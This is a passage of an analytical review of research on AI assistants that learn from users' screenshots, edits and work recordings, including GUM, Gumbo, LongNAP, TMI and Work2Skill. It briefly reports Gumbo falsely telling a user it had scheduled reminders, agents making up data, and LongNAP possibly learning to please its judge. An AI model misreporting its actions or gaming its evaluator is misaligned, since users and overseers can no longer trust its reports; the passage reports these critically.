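In one example, screenshots showed the paper's first author switching between a draft and an ice cream video. GUM generated the statement that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a score of 6. It later generated another statement, also with a score of 6, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. GUM combined the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the score to 10.

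The first author admits to the recipes, but the two observations are better evidence of a habit than of distraction. Someone might look at recipes as a planned break, or send one because a colleague asked for it. Calling it distraction implies that the person would rather have been working, which a screenshot doesn't show.

The privacy filter also relies on the user's habits. It uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. When a professor types his banking password, for example, the filter looks up what GUM already contains about how he shares information, such as his care with passwords and his habit of discussing money only with his wife. The language model then answers five questions, including what kind of information this is, who would receive it and whether it should go any further, and the filter blocks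 the password.

### Eighteen people judge what their email revealed

In the first study, 18 people each gave GUM their last 200 emails and judged ten of the statements it produced. They rated 76% of the statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. The sample covered the whole range of scores, so it can't have included many with the highest. If there were 20, a system that was right on 86% of such statements would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

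Retrieval and revision made little difference to accuracy. Versions of GUM without them were right 73–74% of the time, but a system can easily be accurate by stating only obvious things. When people compared statements, they preferred those from the full system 62% of the time and those from the reduced versions 46% and 42% of the time.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Giving every statement a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, and giving every statement 76% would have scored about 0.18, so GUM's confidence scores were only slightly better than a single well-chosen number. Most of the errors came from confidence scores that were too low,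 which the researchers prefer to scores that are too high.

Participants flagged seven of the 180 statements as violations of their privacy. One person flagged three, and complained that GUM had, with fairly high confidence, treated a phishing email as a sign of their interests. An inbox partly records what other people did, so a stranger can add to the evidence about its owner.

### Five days with Gumbo

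Gumbo is an assistant built on GUM. When GUM produces a new statement, Gumbo retrieves related ones and uses a language model to generate five suggestions. After the first author received a wedding invitation, for example, Gumbo found somewhere to rent a suit within the author's budget.

Gumbo doesn't show every suggestion. Let P be the probability that the user would value it, B the benefit if so, C₁ the cost of an unwanted interruption and C₂ the cost of failing to offer help that the user wanted. Interrupting is worth PB − (1 − P)C₁ and staying silent is worth −PC₂, so Gumbo interrupts when

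P > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂)

If B is 6, C₁ is 4 and C₂ is 2, P has to be above one-third. If the user is rushing to meet a deadline and C₁ rises to 8, P has to be above one-half. Users of the MIT assistants set these thresholds themselves. In Gumbo, a language model estimates all four numbers from what GUM contains, so a mistaken belief about the user can also affect when Gumbo offers a suggestion.

Five people ran Gumbo on their computers for five days and saw no suggestions on the first day. They judged 79% of a sample of GUM's statements accurate. The researchers again describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every statement 50% confidence. The difference is within the margin of error, though it means the good result for email didn't clearly carry over to screenshots.

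Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth were reasonable ideas that Gumbo failed to carry out. It told one person that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to, much as CoScripter reported success after misreading a step. Two of the five participants wanted to keep Gumbo. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one said they would never have installed it otherwise, so the study is weak evidence of how the public would react.

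Some of the best suggestions depended on what people wanted as well as what they usually did. One participant liked to start a new document for each new idea and outline how it related to their work. Gumbo produced such an outline without being asked. GUM had recorded that another participant enjoyed planning trips, and Gumbo offered a few ideas for their honeymoon without trying to plan the whole trip. A forecast that someone will spend the evening planning a trip doesn't show whether they enjoy it.

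Participants disagreed about whether they wanted to read such statements. One felt "so validated" when GUM wrote that they might be stressed by unread emails, while another found such statements judgmental. A participant also objected that the privacy filter had let through sensitive topics because the participant had discussed them with other people, and wanted the filter to be stricter than that behaviour implied.

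### Labelling a month of phone use

In March 2026, the Stanford group tried to predict actions directly in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026). From an existing collection of phone screenshots from 2021, they chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for four weeks. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots covering about 1,800 hours of use.

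A tool called NAPsack turned the screenshots into a written list of actions, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar." On a computer, it groups clicks or keystrokes that come close together and keeps the screenshots from just before and just after each group. It then gives a model up to 60 screenshots at a time to describe. The model can also receive the clicks and keystrokes.

The researchers tested NAPsack on three ten-minute recordings of one author's computer use, for which they had prepared 354 correct descriptions. A second model compared NAPsack's descriptions with the correct ones and gave each sequence a score from 0 to 1:

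| Version of NAPsack | Average score | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording at once | 0.48 | 295 MB |
| 60 screenshots at a time | 0.57 | 295 MB |
| Only screenshots around an action | 0.60 | 76 MB |
| Same, with clicks and keystrokes | 0.70 | 76 MB |

The record of clicks and keystrokes helped most with brief actions, such as typing one command or switching windows. *VideoAgentTrek* also had trouble with key presses that barely changed the screen.

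The phone collection contained no record of taps or typing, so NAPsack labeled it from the screenshots alone. It produced about 360,000 descriptions, each covering about 15 seconds. Their quality is uncertain because NAPsack's labels were tested on computer use, not phone use. When LongNAP's prediction doesn't match the label for what the user did, the error may be in the label.

### A reward for waiting

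LongNAP receives the user's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which cover roughly two minutes. It is based on the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and works in two stages.

Suppose a researcher has just opened critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a short guess about what is going on and uses it to search its notes from earlier predictions. The notes might show that the researcher puts off writing, divides work among coauthors and contacts them on Slack, a messaging service. LongNAP then writes a new explanation using these notes and predicts that the researcher will look through past experimental results and message the coauthors.

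LongNAP learns from what users do next, so nobody has to label data by hand or explain their actions. It makes four attempts at predicting a user's next eight actions. Once those actions are known, a judge (Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash) scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the user did. If the scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely. LongNAP also saves the explanation from the best attempt as a note for later.

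The search for notes strongly favours recent ones. It multiplies a note's relevance by exp(−0.5 × age in days), so a week-old note keeps about 3% of its relevance and a 30-day-old note keeps less than a millionth. This suits daily routines, but the search would hardly ever retrieve notes about the clerk's monthly electricity bill.

For each of the 20 people, the researchers trained a separate LongNAP on two weeks of data, used the third week to choose the best version and tested it on the fourth:

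| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, instructions only | 0.18 |
| Qwen, with relevant past actions | 0.20 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the user's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini, instructions only | 0.26 |
| Gemini, with relevant past actions | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

LongNAP scored 79% higher than the fine-tuned model and 39% higher than the best prompted model. The fine-tuned model was trained with a form of behavioural cloning to reproduce the wording of each action, while LongNAP's training also rewards predictions that express the same meaning in different words.

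The same judge supplied the reward in training and the score in the test, so LongNAP may partly have learned to make predictions that this judge scores highly. Two of the researchers also compared predictions by eye, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, while the best version of Gemini won 59% of its own. This suggests that most of the improvement is real. But much of it depends on knowing the individual. When the researchers trained one LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, it beat the best prompted model by only 13%.

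### What a score of 0.5 means

Shaikh and colleagues counted a prediction as well aligned with what the user did if it scored at least 0.5. By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions succeeded. To measure confidence, they had LongNAP make 20 predictions for the same moment and checked how similar they were. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 26% succeeded.

The judge scores the predicted sequence as a whole rather than counting correct actions. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher switches back and forth between a cricket match and a page of experimental results. A prediction that included only the cricket scored 0.42. One that included both but then moved on to other videos scored 0.52. One that kept switching between the two, with some clicks wrong, scored 0.72. The first was a real prediction, and the researchers wrote the other two to illustrate the upper part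 of the scale.

A prediction can also score poorly even when it correctly identifies what the person is doing. Another user was looking for somewhere to live and clicked on eight properties on a map, one after another. The prediction was that the user would browse rental listings on a map, adjust the price filter and open a listing. It scored 0.20. To illustrate a score of 0.78, the researchers wrote a prediction that named five of the eight map pins in the right places.

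So the 17.1% probably understates how often LongNAP identified the user's activity, but it is the more relevant figure for an assistant that acts on its predictions, because clicking on the wrong property doesn't help the user. The researchers released a demonstration called SleepWalk, which passes LongNAP's predictions to a computer-use agent to carry out. Even the most confident predictions fall short of the 0.5 mark about three times in four. Newer models may do better, but this accuracy is far too low for an assistant to do anything that is hard to undo without asking first.

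### Learning from corrections

When someone edits an assistant's draft, the record contains both what the assistant wrote and what the user wanted instead. This makes an edit more informative than most clicks, and people make edits without meaning to teach the assistant.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a system that infers users' preferences from their edits and describes them in words. If a user rewrites a summary as a list, a language model might compare the two versions and write "prefers bullet points". CIPHER stores this preference with the document. For the next document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their preferences and adds them to the instructions for the draft. Users can read and correct these preferences.

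The researchers measured the user's effort as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Counting whole words, changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" takes two. The user was a simulation by GPT-4, with a different preference for each kind of document, such as a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The total effort over 200 documents was:

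| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Preferences inferred from edits | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Preferences given in words | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The inferred preferences reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, which was 37% and 78% of the reduction from telling the assistant the preferences. The comparison favours telling because the simulated user had a short, exact list of preferences to give. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) that real users may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them.

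Methods that inferred a single preference for every kind of document made the summaries worse than no learning at all. The version of CIPHER whose emails needed the fewest edits was the worst of the four versions at identifying the right preference. It was right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The results varied a lot between runs, but a fall in editing is not enough to show that the assistant has found the user's actual preference.

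In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that a draft influences the person who edits it, so their later system, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote independently. PROSE writes its own version of a text, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, again with a simulated user.

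Misra and colleagues train the model itself. They use each edit in three ways: as a text to imitate, as evidence that the user prefers the new version to the old one, and as a measure of how bad the draft was. These uses can lead to different results. If a busy user fixes only the worst sentence, a model that imitates the edited text will copy the remaining faults, while the comparison shows only that the new version is better. Their method trains several models and tries them on the user to find whose drafts need the least editing. It did better than any one of the three uses alone, but these users were also simulated.

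Real people are harder to learn from than simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two simple methods of this kind. With simulated users, both methods improved after a single edit. With 30 people, who each edited ten summaries for children or for busy managers, one method showed no significant improvement. The other improved, but the people in that group mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspect they were tired. Likewise, a reader may leave a summary unedited because they are satisfied with it or because they can't be bothered to change it.

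The inferred preferences also tended to describe edits without explaining them. One, "the user shortened the summary significantly", was correct but included no length or reason, and later summaries were no shorter. A manager might cut a paragraph because it is too technical, because the boss already knows it or because the text is too long, and each reason implies a different next draft. The study was small, with 8 to 13 people per group, and used simplified versions of the methods, so it doesn't show that learning from edits can't work.

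Some designers leave out users' reasons on purpose. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people coordinate with others by email, has a language model summarise each edit and when it happened, with the instruction "Do not infer motives". This avoids inventing a reason, but the assistant then has little information to guide it when the situation changes.

### Predicting a habit and understanding it

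LongNAP's average score ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, depending on the person. One of the two people with the highest score used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Gemini scored 0.42 for this person without any special training, so LongNAP's advantage was small. The person's next action is usually to click "Next" on a survey, and a system can predict that without any information about why they fill in surveys. They might need the money or enjoy giving their opinions, and these two explanations would lead to different predictions if the surveys stopped paying.

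The house-hunter is the opposite case, in which someone can understand the task and still predict the clicks poorly. Suppose 30 properties on the map fit the house-hunter's budget, and they click on them in no particular order. A friend who knows exactly what they want will still guess the next click correctly only about once in 30 tries, because the task doesn't determine which property comes next.

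How predictable someone is also depends on how finely we describe what they do. For *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 800 hours of one volunteer's life over 126 days with camera glasses. They described the recordings at five levels, from actions of about five seconds to activities of about 39 minutes. A three-hour study session contains thousands of the smallest actions, such as scratching one's nose or adjusting the air conditioning. Meng and colleagues note that these are noisier and less predictable than the broader activities. For an office assistant, only the mistakes that affect the work matter, such as failing to predict which invoices the clerk refers.

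LongNAP writes an explanation before each prediction, and in a test on five people, removing these explanations lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.30. But they may not give the user's real reasons, because the reward depends only on the predicted actions. For the man who files his expenses on the 12th, "he keeps putting it off" and "he thinks the deadline is the 15th" lead to the same prediction and get the same reward. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the explanations are accurate. During training, the notes LongNAP wrote for searching its memory shrank to about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and came to look like search terms, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

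Researchers can ask people about their purposes while collecting the data. For *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a phone manufacturer recorded 90 people's phone use and had them write a short statement of what they intended when they switched apps. Training on the resulting dataset, which also includes many generated examples, raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in identifying the intention behind past actions, but by only 10 in predicting the next intention.

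Their intentions are still immediate goals, such as ordering a latte without ice, and don't show whether the person is trying to drink less coffee. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them do it. If an assistant correctly predicted that the man with the expense report would watch videos instead, and opened them for him, it would make his problem worse.

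Meng and colleagues suggest showing the forecast to the user. In the morning, the system might tell someone that they will probably start work in the afternoon, get distracted by their phone and not resume until the evening. The person could then make a more realistic plan, or put the phone in another room.

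## Turning recordings of work into reusable procedures

When the clerk goes on holiday, the colleague who covers for her needs a procedure that lists the steps and when each one applies, and that still works when the invoices are different. A forecast of the clerk's next eight clicks won't help. AI agents can use the same kind of document. A *skill* is a reusable written procedure that an agent reads before it does a task. It is usually a text file with a name, a sentence about when to use it, and instructions.

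A skill adds structure to a log of what someone did. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gives the example of making a slide's title bold and changing its size to 36 points. The log lists seven actions, including typing "36". The structured version groups the actions under three sub-goals, records what should be true before and after each one, and replaces "36" with a blank for whatever size the user wants next time.

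Several systems from 2026 try to write reusable procedures from recordings of work. They are the most direct test of how much of a task's structure a system can learn by watching, because people can read the procedures and look for what is missing.

### Forty-eight hired workers

Testing this requires recordings of long, realistic tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people through the freelance site Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data, building a company's landing page and designing a logo. The workers could use any software while a program recorded their mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots. Recordings averaged 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls.

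The study compared these people with AI agents. The agents worked at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse and they sometimes made up data. To make the comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that turns a recording into a list of steps. It splits the recording wherever the screen changes a lot. A language model then merges neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose and describes each step in words.

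Each of these workers had one task outside their ordinary job, with written instructions, and worked on it until it was finished. In an ordinary working day, nobody writes down the goal, and several tasks overlap.

### From clicks to a plan

In August 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, introduced a method that starts from a recording alone, with no list of tasks and no description of the goal. Task Model Induction (TMI) uses the language model GPT-5.4 at every stage:

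1. **Name each event.** A click at position (1900.8, 29.5) means nothing by itself. The model compares the screenshots from before and after the click and writes down what the user did, in which application. In this case, the user brought the Codex app to the front.
2. **Group the events into activities.** The model first combines events into actions that each change something, such as rewording a consent form. It works backwards here, because only later events confirm that a change is complete. It then works forwards to combine actions into activities with a single local aim, such as submitting a change request.
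3. **Separate the tasks.** The model goes through the activities in order and adds each one to an existing task or starts a new task. For each task, it keeps a short summary and a list of recurring names. A study's website might appear as "study-frontend" in a code folder and under a different name in the browser, and the list connects the two. A final pass merges tasks that have the same objective.
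4. **Describe each task twice.** One description is a tree that breaks the objective down into sub-goals. The other is a procedure with three building blocks: steps in a fixed order, a loop over a list of items, and a loop that repeats until some condition holds.
5. **Reconcile the two descriptions.** Suppose the procedure has one loop for setting up several accounts, while the tree has a separate sub-goal for each account. The final version keeps the loop and puts the sub-goals inside it. Where the procedure is only a flat list of steps, the tree determines where one phase ends and the next begins.

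Suppose the clerk pays three small invoices, answers an email about her holiday and pays two more. TMI should put the five invoices in one task and the email in another, then describe the first task as a loop that opens each invoice, checks it against the order and pays it.

TMI accepts a loop over items only if the recording contains at least two matching rounds, the same number Eager needed. An ordinary program also checks the output against fixed rules, for example that every activity must appear somewhere in the procedure, and sends any violations back to the language model to fix.

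Naming the events is no longer the hardest part. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 common spreadsheet actions with over 90% accuracy in 25 sessions, using one screenshot every five seconds and no record of clicks. Jiang and colleagues traced TMI's errors to their source and found that naming errors affected about 9% of the goals and 5% of the procedure's parts. Most came from personal browsing and from operations of the recording program itself.

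### The missing "if"

In 1966, Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that three constructions are enough to write any procedure: doing steps in order, repeating them, and choosing between alternatives. TMI uses only the first two, and Eager had no conditionals either. Jiang and colleagues left choices out of TMI because a recording shows what the user did, but usually not the alternatives she didn't take or when she decided.

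If the clerk handles only small invoices during the recording, "for each invoice, pay it" matches everything she did but is still the wrong procedure for her job. If one of the invoices is for $8,000 and she sends it to her manager, TMI can record that she paid four invoices and referred one, but it has no way to express the condition "if the amount is over $5,000".

TMI does infer one kind of condition, which is when to stop repeating steps. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a developer changes a website, rebuilds it and tests it until the test passes. As with Eager's loops, the recording fits more than one stopping condition, since the developer may have stopped because the test passed or because it was time for lunch. Eager chose by a fixed rule, whereas a language model can use what it knows about why people test websites. That knowledge is less help if the clerk stops after paying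 twelve invoices, because she may have run out of invoices or reached a daily limit on payments.

More recordings would show more of the alternatives. *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) describes a system that sorts traces into scenarios and drafts a skill for each path. But seeing all the alternatives can take many recordings. Suppose a task has five independent yes-or-no decisions, each of which goes the less common way 10% of the time. One recording shows one of 2⁵ = 32 possible paths. Ten recordings have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of showing the less common side of a particular decision, and about a 12% chance (0.65⁵) of showing it for all five. With fifty recordings, the chance for all five rises to 97%.

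Even then, the system has to work out what each choice depends on, as with the clerk's two possible rules. It also has to recognise that recordings with different steps belong to the same task.

### How much of the work TMI recovers

Jiang and colleagues tested TMI on 38 of the recordings from Wang and colleagues, which covered 15 tasks and totaled 42.8 hours. Each recording contained one assigned task, so the researchers created mixed work artificially. To make each of 126 mixtures, they took between 2 and 15 recordings, cut each recording into two to four pieces and shuffled the pieces together.

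They scored the results with the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how often the method was right to put a pair of activities in the same task or in different ones. The index is corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. Suppose the clerk's morning contains three invoice activities and three holiday activities, and the method puts one of the holiday activities with the invoices. It has correctly kept four pairs together, while a random grouping with the same group sizes would correctly keep 2.8 pairs together on average. The maximum used in the formula is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

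TMI averaged 0.974, and its count of the tasks was wrong by about half a task on average. It couldn't have separated the tasks by looking only at which application was open, because 97% of the pairs of tasks shared one. Real work may be harder to separate, because people often switch away for a single email, whereas every piece in these mixtures contained at least ten activities. Each task in a mixture also came from a different worker, whose file names may have made the task easier to identify.

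TMI was also good at identifying the goal, at least in the sense of what the worker had to produce. Two language models compared the tasks TMI found in each recording with the task the worker had been given. GPT-5.5 found a match in 36 of the 38 recordings, and Claude Sonnet 5 found one in 34.

The judges then checked TMI's descriptions of the steps against the record of activities. For comparison, they also checked the steps produced by Wang and colleagues' program and by GPT-5.4 when it wrote the whole task model in one attempt:

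| Step descriptions judged accurate | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| TMI | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' program | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 in one attempt | 23.4% | 47.8% |

Both judges rated TMI best, but its lead over Wang and colleagues' program was 45 percentage points with one and 19 with the other, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When Jiang and colleagues ran the whole method three more times, GPT-5.5 judged an average of 69.1% of the descriptions accurate. They describe the 74.9% as the share of the worker's steps that TMI reconstructed, but the judges measured something slightly different, the share of TMI's own descriptions that were accurate.

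Working out the goals and the procedure separately seems to have helped. When the model produced the procedure alone, GPT-5.5 judged 63.2% of the descriptions accurate, compared with 56.0% when the model produced both in a single pass. The second judge's ratings, however, showed almost no difference between the single pass and the full method on this measure.

GPT-5.5 also agreed with 88.5% of TMI's choices between a fixed sequence and the two kinds of loop. But none of these tests would detect a missing "if", because the judges compared each procedure with the recording. The procedure "for each invoice, pay it" exactly matches a recording of five small payments, even if the user would handle a large invoice differently.

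TMI did worse on passages where the work was messy. Workers corrected errors in 89% of the recordings and searched for something in 87%. In both kinds of passage, GPT-5.5 rated 66.7% of the step descriptions accurate, compared with 79.9% where the work went smoothly. It agreed with about 60% of the points where TMI began and ended a sub-goal, compared with 79% in smooth passages. The exception was passages where people went back and revised their work. GPT-5.5 rated 84.8% of those descriptions accurate, but there were only 34 such passages.

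These passages may contain some of the best evidence about conditions. If the clerk starts to pay an invoice, notices the amount, cancels the payment and sends the invoice to her manager, the recording shows both alternatives and what she was looking at when she changed her mind. A system that reduced this to "send the invoice to the manager" would lose that evidence.

### Thirteen tasks out of seventy

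A procedure is useful if it helps someone do a task that wasn't in the recording. Jiang and colleagues tested this on *held-out tasks*, which they kept out of the learning data. The tasks came from *SkillLearnBench*, a collection that Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built to test methods of writing skills. It has 20 families of similar tasks, such as filling in court forms, planning trips and organising messy files.

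For each family, Jiang and colleagues took one successful demonstration and used TMI to turn it into a task model. They gave this to the skill-writing tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested the resulting skill on other tasks in the same family. A small model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the skills and did the tasks:

| What the agent had to read | Held-out tasks solved | If there were 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
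| No skill | 8.57% | 6 |
| Skill written by an expert | 10.00% | 7 |
| Skill from the raw demonstration or a summary of it, whichever did better | 14.29% | 10 |
| Skill from TMI's task model | 18.57% | 13 |

The paper doesn't give the number of held-out tasks, but all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 70. Leaving out one task per family from the full collection of 100 would give 80, which doesn't fit the percentages. If there were 70, the 30% improvement that Jiang and colleagues report is an increase from ten tasks to thirteen.

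A three-task lead is weak evidence that TMI's skills are better. In the best case for TMI, its skills solved the same ten tasks as the alternative and three more. If the two were equally good, TMI would still have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three tasks on which they differed. All the tasks in a family also use the same skill, so one skill that happened to turn out well could account for the whole difference.

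GPT-5-mini gained little from the expert-written skills because it couldn't make use of them, so its result doesn't show that a system learns more from watching than from good written instructions. The instructions evidently contained what a capable agent needed. When Zhong and colleagues tested expert-written skills for these tasks with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 10.17% of the tasks without a skill and 74.50% with one. They had kept only tasks that an agent could solve at least once with the expert's skill, which favours written instructions, but that can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 64 points and GPT-5-mini gained one and a half.

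The demonstrations may also have depended on written instructions. Jiang and colleagues collected no new data from people for this test, so the demonstrations probably came from AI agents, which seldom solve these tasks without a written skill. The test gives some evidence that a weak agent gets more from an organised account of a demonstration than from the raw record. To compare watching with written instructions, researchers would need to give human demonstrations and expert instructions to an agent that can use both.

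### Recordings with the goal attached

*Work2Skill* (October 2026) describes a larger test with stronger agents. It starts from the problem that a request such as "submit my reimbursement" leaves out which website to use, which receipts to attach and what to check first. The researchers recorded 350 successful demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total. Of these, 64 were of everyday tasks from the MyPCBench collection and 286 of tasks from OSWorld-Verified.

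The recorder captures the screen, clicks, keystrokes and, where possible, the names of buttons and boxes, which many programs provide for screen readers. An AI agent then reads the task's instruction, looks through the recording, drafts a skill and rechecks the recording for anything unclear. It is told to replace details of the demonstration with general descriptions, such as "the date in the request". Unlike TMI, this agent starts with the goal in words, so it only has to learn how to reach it.

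The researchers scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit. They tested the skills on the demonstrated tasks and on 64 altered versions of the everyday tasks. In one altered task, the agent had to book a flight to a different destination, on a different date and with a different seat preference. The average scores rose by:

| Agent | Everyday tasks, as demonstrated | Everyday tasks, altered | OSWorld-Verified tasks, as demonstrated |
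|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

The gains on the demonstrated tasks are hard to interpret, because the skill's author had seen someone do the same task. The altered tasks are a better test, and the average gain there was nearly as large, at 7.3 points compared with 7.8. So the skills contained more than the answers to particular tasks. The gap between the two gains was larger when counting only tasks that the agent completed in full. With skills, GPT-5.5 completed 16 more of the demonstrated everyday tasks than without them, but only six more of the altered ones.

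The altered tasks used the same applications, and their instructions included the new details. But nobody tells the clerk's replacement about the limit when an $8,000 invoice arrives.

How much an agent learns from a recording also depends on which model writes the skills. Using the same recordings, skills written by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score on the demonstrated everyday tasks by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.5 when GPT-5.5 wrote its own. This is another reason not to conclude much about learning by watching from a test in which GPT-5-mini wrote all the skills.

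The type of recording also affected the score. Without the selected screenshots, GPT-5.5's score fell by 10.6 points, to about the same level as with no skill. Removing either the names of the controls or the record of keystrokes lowered the score by at least five points.

*Work2Skill* partly addresses the missing "if". When the recording leaves something uncertain, the skill's author must either include a check that the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation. A skill for the clerk's job might warn that the recording shows only small payments, so the agent could ask about the $8,000 invoice instead of paying it. But the skill's author has to notice the gap first, and nothing in a recording of five small payments suggests that large ones are different.

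*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* reports a weaker result. Its system sorts pieces of recorded activity into candidate skills and uses them to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy on individual steps rose only from 18.5% to 20.5%, and the researchers found no verified broad transfer to other kinds of task. This doesn't contradict the *Work2Skill* result, because this system trained the model on labels for the skills, whereas *Work2Skill* gave the agent a text to read.

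### Learning from ordinary browsing

In *Work2Skill*, demonstrators performed each task for the recording. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the Japanese company NEC that instead learns from traces of a user's ordinary browsing, recorded in the background once the user has agreed. A language model divides the record into episodes, summarises them and produces a timeline of the user's activities, a list of tasks and a set of wiki pages. The wiki is meant to hold the rules and conventions that companies rarely write down, such as who approves what.

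The user can read and edit all of this, and the agent searches it when a request is vague or contains company jargon. If the clerk found a page with the instruction to pay each invoice on arrival, she could add "up to $5,000". Oyamada and colleagues expect the system's inferences from watching to be incomplete, and they rely on users to correct them.

The researchers haven't yet tested whether the system learns such rules from real employees. They used successful runs by a browser agent in place of a person's work. The tasks were routine jobs in business software, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. The system turned the runs into about 277 wiki pages in six categories, and the researchers added one category at a time.

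The agent succeeded about 51% of the time without any pages, and adding them raised that rate by up to ten percentage points. Complete records of earlier runs worked best when all six categories were available, but lowered the success rate by two points when only one was. Short scripts and summaries gave steadier results. For catalogue orders, adding 48 scripts raised the success rate from 75% to 99%.

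This shows that notes on earlier work can make an agent more reliable at similar work. It is weaker evidence about learning from people. As Oyamada and colleagues point out, real recordings would also contain failures, interruptions and detours. And because the runs came from an agent, the notes described procedures an agent could already carry out and included no unwritten company rules.

The script for ordering a laptop does include a condition. The agent has to go through the software options and tick each box "if required". The script shows where the agent has to choose, and the person ordering the laptop says which software she needs. A similar script for the clerk's job ("refer the invoice if required") would be useless, because her $5,000 limit isn't in the request or on the invoice.

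Oyamada and colleagues expect the system to ignore most of a user's mistakes because it gives more weight to frequent actions. It would probably also ignore rare exceptions for the same reason. If the clerk pays one large electricity bill a month and refers every other large invoice, the payment looks like a mistake. She could add the exception to the wiki herself, but only if she noticed it was missing.

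### Products that ask users to explain

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell assistants that turn a recording into a skill. OpenAI released its version, Record & Replay, for Codex on 18 June 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* reports that it is now also in the ChatGPT desktop app. Anthropic added a similar feature to Claude in July. Both run on Macs.

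OpenAI suggests using its *Record & Replay* feature to file an expense or download a recurring report. The user performs the task once, and Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use it, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI recommends the feature for tasks with stable steps and a clear definition of success.

A recording mainly supplies the steps of a task, so the user still has to explain the goal and the conditions in words. OpenAI advises people to state their goal before recording, along with any details that will vary each time. It also advises them to add preferences afterwards that the recording doesn't show, such as naming conventions and "decision points".

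Anthropic's version records the screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends narrating the recording because this gives Claude information that isn't on the screen, "like why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". Both examples involve branching, which TMI leaves out. The experiments in which people taught a simulated car also supported combining instructions with demonstrations.

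If a new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude can propose changes to that skill. The clerk could therefore record a payment one week and a referral the next, giving Claude an example of each. She would still need to mention the limit.

Reading the draft is a good way to catch a wrong step, but it is less reliable for catching a missing exception, because nothing in the text draws attention to the gap and experts often forget to mention exceptions in the first place. A conversation may work better. Artificial Corner's *Before You Create a Claude Skill, Read This*, a newsletter article for Claude users, recommends describing a task by typing rather than recording it when it has many "it depends" moments, because the discussion brings out the different cases. This is one user's advice, not a test result, but it fits the other evidence.

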